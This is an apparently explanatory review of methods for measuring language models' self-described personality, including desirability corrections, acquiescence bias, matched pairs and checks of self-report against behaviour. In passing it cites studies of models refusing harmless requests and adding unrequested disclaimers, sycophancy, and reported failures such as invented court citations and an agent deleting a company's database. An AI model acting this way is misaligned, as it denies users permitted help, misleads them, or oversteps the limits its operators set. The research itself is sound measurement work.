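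In the five-word example, shuffling and then regressing each respondent's ratings would give "bold" and "cautious" an average correlation of −0.37, so a value of −0.74 is much weaker evidence that they are opposites than it would otherwise be. "Kind" and "cruel" would average 0.22, so the correction alone makes these opposites correlate positively.

One can check the effect of dropping the first component by generating artificial ratings from the evaluative loadings and noise alone, then dropping the component from those ratings. Any correlations that remain come from the method. This is a better check than shuffling, because shuffled data have no evaluative axis to remove.

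### Matched statements put to nine models

Okada and colleagues tested whether pairing items of similar desirability reduces self-flattery in language models. They used questionnaire statements, but the method could also work for adjectives. An optimization program chose 30 pairs from 98 statements about the Big Five. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each trait appeared 12 times. The program first minimized the largest gap in desirability within a pair, then reduced the gaps overall. On a scale from 1 to 9, the largest gap was 0.18 and the average was 0.03. One pair was "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", which both had a desirability of 8.07.

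The nine models were three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The 50 personas had known Big Five profiles, described with adjectives from the list of 104 and qualifiers such as "very" or "a bit". Every persona rated the 60 statements one at a time, from 1 to 7, and also compared the statements in each pair, on a scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". The personas did both tasks under the honest instruction and under the flattering one.

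Counting choices would have given scores with a fixed total, so the researchers used a statistical model that treats each choice as a comparison of two underlying strengths. They considered effect sizes up to 0.2 negligible, those between 0.2 and 0.5 possibly acceptable, and those above 0.5 too large.

With single ratings, all 45 model-trait combinations shifted significantly in the desirable direction, and the models' overall effects were mostly above 0.5. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, and the overall effects typically fell to the negligible or possibly acceptable range, though some models still showed a noticeable shift in the desirable direction.

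The matched pairs often recovered the personas' intended profiles less accurately than single ratings did, though for most models the correlation between intended and estimated profiles was still 0.50 or more. Okada and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because 60 ratings contain more information than 30 comparisons. They recommend matched pairs where there is an incentive to give socially desirable answers, and single ratings where the aim is to recover a persona under honest conditions.

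Having fewer answers could also have made the matched pairs look better in the other comparison. Fewer answers make the scores noisier, so the shifts vary more. The effect size is divided by that variation, so it can fall even if the average shift does not. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the average honest and flattering profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also much closer together with matched pairs.

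A more basic problem with matching is that it hides real differences in overall desirability along with self-flattery. In almost every pair, the persona must choose between two compliments or two criticisms. A persona that really is kinder, calmer and harder-working than another may make much the same choices, because it is better on both traits in each pair. The personas' profiles followed the correlations usually found in people, which include such differences, so hiding them probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

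GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability and were also among the nine respondents. The pairs are therefore matched on those two models' own ratings, which may make it harder for them than for the Claude models to describe themselves favorably.

None of the 2025 and 2026 model studies described so far built an adjective set by the full sequence of screening, grouping, pairing and balancing for desirability. Okada and colleagues came closest, but they started with a finished questionnaire. Prama and colleagues used 464 ready-made pairs and dealt with desirability only in the prompt, which instructed each model to rate its actual behaviour rather than its ideal behaviour or safety guidelines.

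### Does desirability carry substance?

Every correction assumes that the evaluative part of the ratings is mostly unwanted. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa objected in 1983. As Saucier and colleagues summarize it, they argued that removing desirability tends to make ratings less valid, meaning that the ratings agree less well with outside evidence. Someone who claims every good quality may be boasting, but may really be kind, calm and reliable. Saucier and colleagues largely accept this and say that the correction removes important substance as well as style.

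They reply that people's self-ratings agree more with their acquaintances' ratings on neutral scales. They compared 361 Germans' self-ratings with ratings by someone who knew them. The average correlation was 0.56 for the neutral scales, 0.52 for the Big Five and 0.44 for the words that best marked the general contrast between good and bad. The neutral scales did best even though they were the least reliable. After adjustment for reliability, the correlations were 0.86, 0.64 and 0.59, respectively. The adjustment rests on assumptions that may not hold, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

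Even so, 0.44 is well above zero, which suggests that the evaluative part isn't only self-flattery. Participants chose the acquaintances themselves, so some of the agreement may reflect shared goodwill, but it would be rash to assume that all of it does.

*When Personality Psychologists Are High* (Replication Index, 2019) argues that researchers inferred a general factor of good personality from a model that did not control for rating bias. Even if that is right, a particular person's high self-ratings could still be accurate.

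*The Personality Illusion (2025)* compared models' self-reports before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. Afterward, the models generally described themselves as more open, agreeable and self-regulated, and less neurotic. The training may have changed only how they describe themselves. Or it may have made their conduct more agreeable, in which case correcting for social desirability would remove a real effect.

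Some evidence suggests that the correlations between models' self-ratings come partly from a shared style of answering. Martorell and Bianchi compared the correlations among four passing states in models' self-ratings with those in probes of their internal activity. In four of the six pairs of states, the ratings were correlated more strongly than the probe readings, or in the opposite direction. Social desirability is one possible reason, though the study did not single it out.

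Removing answering style, meaning differences in how models use the scale, can also make self-reports more useful, but not always. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs (2026)* covered 11 models. On one task, removing these differences raised the correlation between self-reports and behaviour from 0.22 to 0.46. On a test of implicit bias, the relationship was close to zero or weakly positive in a similar comparison.

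A researcher should keep the evaluative score as a separate result and compare both the corrected and uncorrected ratings with an outside measure, such as users' ratings of the same chatbots. If the uncorrected ratings on "kind" predict how kind users find each chatbot and the corrected ones do not, the evaluative part contained information about conduct. If the corrected ratings predict users' ratings better than the uncorrected ones do, the evaluative part was mostly self-praise.

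## Giving the adjectives to a language model and testing the result

The way a researcher turns a balanced adjective set into questions affects which words work and which biases get into the ratings. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these biases can be larger than any differences in character between the models.

### Three response formats

The simplest format is to show the model one adjective and have it rate the word, for example from 1 ("does not describe me") to 7 ("describes me very well"). The model can then accept both "bold" and "cautious", or neither. But it may also agree with adjectives regardless of their meaning, a bias called acquiescence, so the adjective set needs near-antonyms to detect it.

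A model may also answer 5 on one run and 6 on the next. Researchers can average many runs or, if the provider shares the probabilities the model assigned to each number, use those to calculate an expected rating. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the expected rating is 5.7. Juan Manuel Contreras compared the two methods in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, averages over 30 runs correlated at 0.999 with the expected ratings, so one call per word can replace 30.

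A bipolar scale fits two words into one question, which helps with long lists, but the pairs have to be real opposites. A model may also tend to choose one end of the scale regardless of the words, so it is best to show each pair in both orders, such as "quiet–talkative" and "talkative–quiet".

Choices between traits avoid numbers altogether. In the task that Maiya and colleagues used, a model adopts one of two traits and a judge model identifies which. After many such contests, every trait has a record of wins and losses, which researchers can convert to Elo scores, a system invented for ranking chess players. The expected result for trait i against trait j is

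expected(i) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))

where R is a trait's current score. A trait with a lead of 200 points should win about 76 percent of the time. After each contest the winner gains K × (1 − its expected result), where K is a constant that sets the size of the steps, and the loser drops by the same amount. If "poetic" beats "concise" when both have 1,000 points and K is 32, their new scores are 1,016 and 984.

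Elo scores compare traits only within one model. The total number of points never changes, so the scores have the same spurious negative correlations as other scores with a fixed total. A trait's score also depends on the traits it is compared with, and "patient" will score higher in a set full of insults. The adjective set therefore has to be the same for every model, and its words should be similarly desirable, as in the matched pairs of Okada and colleagues. If a judge reads the replies, the scores describe how the model writes, which may differ from how it would rate itself.

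### Prama and colleagues' procedure in full

The study by Prama and colleagues is a complete example of the bipolar format. In the prompt, they presented the task as a psychometric assessment and told the model to think of typical conversations, judge each pair independently, and use the whole scale from 0 to 100 without defaulting to round numbers. Each of the 22 models rated 464 ready-made pairs in separate calls, for a total of 10,208 ratings.

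Many of the pairs are not opposites. The list includes "charming–trusting", "serious–bold" and even "orange–purple", and a rating of 50 on "charming–trusting" could describe almost anyone. But some of the pairs overlap, which allows a check that needs only the model's own answers. Suppose each rating reflects how much better the right-hand word fits than the left-hand one. There are then two routes from "playful" to "bold", and they should give the same total:

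| Route | Ratings | Distances from 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| playful–serious, serious–bold | 70, 40 | +20, −10 | +10 |
| playful–shy, shy–bold | 45, 65 | −5, +15 | +10 |

If a model's totals often disagree, it is not rating the words consistently.

Prama and colleagues' own consistency score measures how well a model's ratings fit the way traits go together in fictional characters, so a model whose ratings described a coherent villain would score well. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest score in the open-source group (0.49), and its most pronounced traits included "lewd", "genocidal" and "traitorous". The gap between closed and open models may also have little to do with whether they can be downloaded, because the closed-source group for this test includes DeepSeek V3, which scored 0.77 and which the researchers list as open-source elsewhere.

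Each model rated each pair only once, so the score can't show whether a model would give the same answers twice. Prama and colleagues also give conflicting values for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They give it as 1.0 in one passage and as 0 for the closed-source models in another, so readers can't tell how much a second round of ratings might have differed.

### Who or what counts as a respondent

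The meaning of a correlation between two adjectives depends on what each row of ratings represents. Using a different model for each row is the closest equivalent to a study of people. A negative correlation between "bold" and "cautious" then means that models with higher self-ratings on "bold" tend to have lower self-ratings on "cautious".

If the rows are personas played by one model, the correlation shows which traits go together in the model's portrayals, though the persona descriptions may already have paired them. If the rows are fine-tuned variants, which are copies of one model with different further training, the correlation shows which self-descriptions tend to change together during training.

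Repeated runs of one model are the easiest rows to collect and the least informative. If the model rates each word in a separate call, its rating of "bold" in run 12 is no more related to its rating of "cautious" in run 12 than to the one in run 13, so the expected correlation is zero even for perfect opposites. If it rates all the words in one conversation, the ratings can be related, but partly because the model can see its earlier answers. Contreras gave each item to each model 30 times and weighted the runs so that every model counted once.

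This leaves few respondents. With 25 independent models, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.20. A set of 60 adjectives has 1,770 pairs, and if none of them were related, about 44 would still correlate at −0.40 or lower by chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 takes about 100 models, and models from the same developer are not fully independent. The 244 models in Zierahn and colleagues' study came from only 49 families. Researchers should therefore choose their pairs from human ratings, where samples of 500 are feasible, and use the models to test the finished set.

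### A lean toward one end of the scale

Adding models reduces sampling error but not bias. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) studied directional response bias, the tendency to answer toward one end of a scale regardless of the item's content. Acquiescence is one form of it.

In one study, 56 models answered a 300-statement Big Five inventory, and their answers were compared with those of 20,993 people. Between 40 and 60 percent of the statements for each trait are reversed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary statement and "I keep my cool" is reversed. People who agreed more with the ordinary statements tended to agree less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Models that agreed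 more with the ordinary statements also tended to agree more with the reversed ones, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81.

A short calculation converts these figures into shares of variance. Let T be a respondent's trait, measured from the middle of the scale, and B its bias. Apart from noise, its average answer lies T + B above the middle on ordinary statements and −T + B above it on reversed ones. If T and B are independent, the correlation between the two averages is

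ρ = (variance of B − variance of T) / (variance of B + variance of T)

so the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism in the models, ρ was 0.68, which gives 84 percent. Over the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people.

These percentages depend on how much the models differ in their traits as well as on how biased they are. If every assistant had learned the same character, even a small bias would account for most of the remaining differences. Also, 46 of the 56 models were small open ones, with at most 70 billion parameters. Five of these gave every statement the same number, but leaving them out did not change the pattern. The ten proprietary models had weaker positive correlations. Their typical bias matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and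 was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. A study of only leading models would therefore probably find a share below 81 percent, but ten models are too few to estimate how far below.

Bias can also make a bad scale look reliable. Meyer and colleagues analysed 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. The more reversed items a scale had, the less its items correlated with each other, and this relationship was stronger for models (−0.95) than for people (−0.41). On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how closely related a scale's items are, reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the correlations between items fell to about zero. An adjective set of "talkative", "outgoing" and "lively" could therefore have excellent reliability even if the models differed only in their tendency to choose high numbers.

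### Using pairs to measure and cancel the bias

A pair of near-antonyms provides one ordinary item and one reversed item. Half the difference between the two ratings estimates the trait, and half their sum, minus the middle of the scale, estimates the bias. On a scale from 1 to 7, three models might answer like this:

| | talkative | quiet | Trait (half the difference) | Bias (half the sum, minus 4) |
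|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Model C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Judging by "talkative" alone, A resembles C and differs from B. With the bias removed, A and B are equally talkative.

The method assumes that the two words are exact opposites, but most near-antonyms are contraries, which means that neither word may fit. A respondent who spends an ordinary amount may rate both "generous" and "stingy" 2, and half the sum then gives an estimated bias of −2 even though both answers are accurate. Averaging the estimate over many pairs on different subjects reduces this problem, because few respondents will fit neither word, or both words, in most of the pairs.

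Subtracting opposites does not remove self-praise. Meyer and colleagues point out that their calculation counts social desirability as part of the trait, because a flattering answer means agreeing with some statements and disagreeing with others. Peabody's sets of four words, which give separate scores for tightness and evaluation, deal with both self-praise and directional bias. Suppose a model rates "thrifty" 6, "stingy" 4, "generous" 5 and "extravagant" 3. Its tightness score is 1 and its evaluation score is 2, and adding a point to every rating would change neither. The average of the four ratings is 4.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint of 4 and shows a lean toward high numbers.

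For bipolar items, the same correction requires asking the model each item in both orders. Suppose the scale runs from 0 at the left-hand word to 100 at the right-hand word, and a model answers 70 on "quiet–talkative" and 50 on "talkative–quiet". Its corrected talkativeness score is (70 + 100 − 50)/2 = 60, and its bias toward the right-hand end is (70 + 50 − 100)/2 = 10 points. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for every item did not solve the problem. They suggest reversing it for half the items but had not tested this.

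A lean of this kind could explain part of the contradictory profile that Prama and colleagues obtained from Llama 4. Its most pronounced traits included "kind", "respectful", "traitorous", "apathetic" and "physical". In the published list, all five are right-hand words, opposite "cruel", "rude", "loyal", "curious" and "intellectual". But "ferocious", another of the most pronounced traits, is a left-hand word, so the lean can't explain the whole profile. Asking about each pair in both orders would have shown whether the lean contributed.

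### Parallel forms and the two-process theory

If bias can produce a reliable-looking scale, researchers need better evidence that the scale measures something about the models. One way to get it is to measure the same trait with entirely different wording. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) did this with questionnaire statements in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. In earlier work, they had found that models differed most in how far they described themselves as having experiences. They now expected this difference to divide into two dimensions, one covering distress, loss of control, personal flaws and risky ambitions, and the other covering warmth, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning.

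Each dimension had 24 items in three parallel forms with no text in common. The first form used existing questionnaire items, the second paraphrased them, and the third expressed the same ideas through new examples. The test also included two pairs of antonyms to check for acquiescence and two items repeated word for word. Each item was presented in a separate conversation.

Among 41 models, scores for the same dimension on different forms correlated at 0.84 on average, and scores for different dimensions at 0.27. Alpha was between 0.82 and 0.94. The scores correlated at 0.93 with answers the same models had given to the original items eight months earlier.

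Only four of the 24 items on each scale were reversed, so acquiescence probably raised these reliabilities. But it can't easily explain the gap between 0.84 and 0.27, because a general tendency to give high ratings would raise scores on both dimensions. The antonym pairs support this interpretation. In a second round with 183 open models, the correlation between the two dimensions fell from 0.36 to 0.03 after the researchers controlled for acquiescence. The acquiescence index was rough, with only four items, but without it the two dimensions would have looked related.

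Single items were much less dependable than whole scales. For each item, the researchers compared how much the models differed when describing themselves with how much they differed when simulating a typical person. The correlation between this statistic and its earlier value was 0.54 with the same wording, 0.39 with paraphrases and 0.11 with new examples. A finding about one adjective, such as "anxious", may likewise disappear when a close synonym replaces it.

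Plisiecki and colleagues also attribute the answers to post-training, which turns a program that predicts text into an assistant. In their account, post-training gives the model a warm description of itself and discourages it from claiming distress or other states that developers consider unsafe. The second effect, they argue, is an indirect form of socially desirable responding, in which the people who prepared the training data manage the impression and the model only reproduces it.

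The evidence for the first process is strong. The researchers measured 67 models before and after post-training, and warmth rose by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose in 62 of the 67, and the average change was positive for all 11 organizations. Part of the change may come from a difference in procedure, because models without post-training can't follow a chat format and the researchers had to restrict those models' answers to the numbers on the scale.

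The evidence for the second is mixed. Average distress scores hardly changed (+0.04), because scores rose for some organizations' models and fell for others. One Qwen model's score fell from 0.47 to 0.08. Larger models reported less distress after post-training (a correlation of −0.42 with size) but not before it (0.11). The researchers had not predicted this result and say it needs confirmation.

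They also point out that the models with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 for themselves but at 0.47 when they simulated a person. The models can therefore produce higher ratings, but this doesn't show that they are withholding anything, because a calm person would also say that a typical person is more anxious than they are. The low self-ratings could be accurate. An adjective set should keep words for feelings, such as "anxious" and "affectionate", separate from words for conduct, such as "cautious" and "polite", because training may affect the two differently.

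### Do self-ratings match conduct?

A stable, well-balanced profile may still be wrong about how the model behaves. Contreras tested this with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers of 25 models formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each had an alpha of at least 0.93.

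Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three language models rated all 2,500. The models' self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human and machine ratings of the replies correlated at 0.51, so the replies differed in ways that the self-ratings could have reflected.

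| Factor | Self-ratings and human ratings | Self-ratings and machine ratings | Human and machine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Guardedness is the clearest failure of self-report, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people found it slightly more guarded than average. Self-ratings of verbosity did best, though with 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. These ratings had little relation to the replies' word counts (0.12), so they may reflect unrequested additions more than length.

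The figures for responsiveness show the risk of using a language model as the outside observer. Self-ratings agreed much better with the machine judges than with people, perhaps because the judges and the models they rated share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like. A researcher who used only the machine judges would have concluded that the scale was valid.

The average correlation of 0.09 between the self-ratings and the human ratings is far below the agreement between people and their acquaintances in Saucier and colleagues' German sample, even allowing for raters who had read only a few replies. The study does not prove that self-ratings are useless, because each correlation has a standard error of about 0.20 and the human ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62.

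*The Personality Illusion*, by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, tested whether a model's self-ratings on the Big Five and on self-regulation predicted its behaviour. The researchers made the comparison within each of 12 models by varying the instructions, the temperature and the random seed. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, implicit bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy, defined as switching to a user's opinion on a moral dilemma. About 24 percent of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52 percent of these ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

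A self-rating could predict a chatbot's behaviour reliably and still fail that comparison, if the direction wasn't the one psychologists would expect. For Qwen3-235B, 82 percent of the relationships had the expected direction, significantly better than chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68 and 64 percent, too close to chance to count as successes.

When Han and colleagues told models to adopt an agreeable persona, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but did not reliably become more sycophantic. The effect on sycophancy was near zero with one way of writing the persona and small with another. Studies that use personas as respondents can therefore find a neat structure in the self-ratings that has little to do with how the personas behave.

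Much the same team later found conditions in which self-reports do predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues replaced broad traits with questions about the task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. Big Five ratings given in the same conversation as these tasks correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07. Results also varied widely between models, with an average correlation over all tasks of 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

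A model that has just written that it will be careful may act carefully because that statement is still in its context. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The relationship between self-report and behavior disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias. Even in the shared conversation, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers (−0.59). That self-report would help predict behavior only for someone who already knew the relationship was negative.

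Kocielnik and colleagues note that broad traits predict single behaviours only weakly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. An adjective such as "cautious" is at least as broad as a Big Five item, so there is little reason to expect it to predict how many cards a model turns over. It is more likely to predict an average over many situations. The low correlations in Contreras's study, which averaged ratings over 20 prompts, are therefore more worrying for adjective sets than the failures on single tasks.

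### Checks for a new adjective set

The first thing to test is whether the models' ratings are consistent. A researcher can collect 30 ratings of each word from each model, split them in half and correlate the halves across models, then repeat this some months later. In Contreras's study, such correlations between runs were at least 0.965 for the five factors. The test is too easy at a temperature of zero, because the model will give almost the same answer every time. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is also stable, so a word that passes may still measure only the bias.

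The two words of a pair should also correlate negatively across models once the researcher has removed acquiescence and the evaluative part. The estimate of acquiescence has to come from other pairs, because subtracting the average of "talkative" and "quiet" from both words leaves each model with two scores that differ only in sign, and these would correlate at −1 whatever the words were. With 25 models, the correlation for one pair is imprecise, but an average over 20 pairs is more precise. That average should be clearly more negative than the average for mismatched words, such as "talkative" and "messy", after the same correction.

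The structure should then hold for models that were not used to build the set. Plisiecki and colleagues randomly split their 41 models in half 100 times, selecting items with one half and testing them on the other. The reliabilities and the match with the original dimensions stayed within 0.03 of the full-sample values. Models in one half can still be closely related to models in the other, so leaving out one developer at a time is a useful further test. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed a great deal (its congruence with the original fell to 0.61). The overall structure changed little when any other developer was left out.

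Researchers should test the effect of rewording separately. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares answers under two sets of instructions with the same meaning. The ratings of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, while those of other models changed more, some mainly in one language. The new wording also affected how often models declined to give a score, especially on the Big Five questionnaire. A researcher using an adjective set should vary the adjectives as well as the instructions. The groups of near-synonyms from the clustering stage can supply a parallel form, with "chatty" and "reserved" in place of "talkative" and "quiet". If the two forms rank the models differently, the ratings depend on the particular words.

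The last check is to compare the models' self-ratings with their behavior. Besides collecting users' ratings of each chatbot, the researcher can count specific acts, such as refusals of harmless requests. The researcher should state in advance which adjective is expected to predict which act, because 60 adjectives and ten kinds of act give 600 correlations, about 30 of which will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Prama and colleagues compared the models' self-ratings with reported failures, including invented court citations and an agent that deleted a company's database. Such cases show that a model that calls itself careful can still do serious damage. A researcher has to count every model's failures on the same tasks to find out whether the models that call themselves more careful do less damage.
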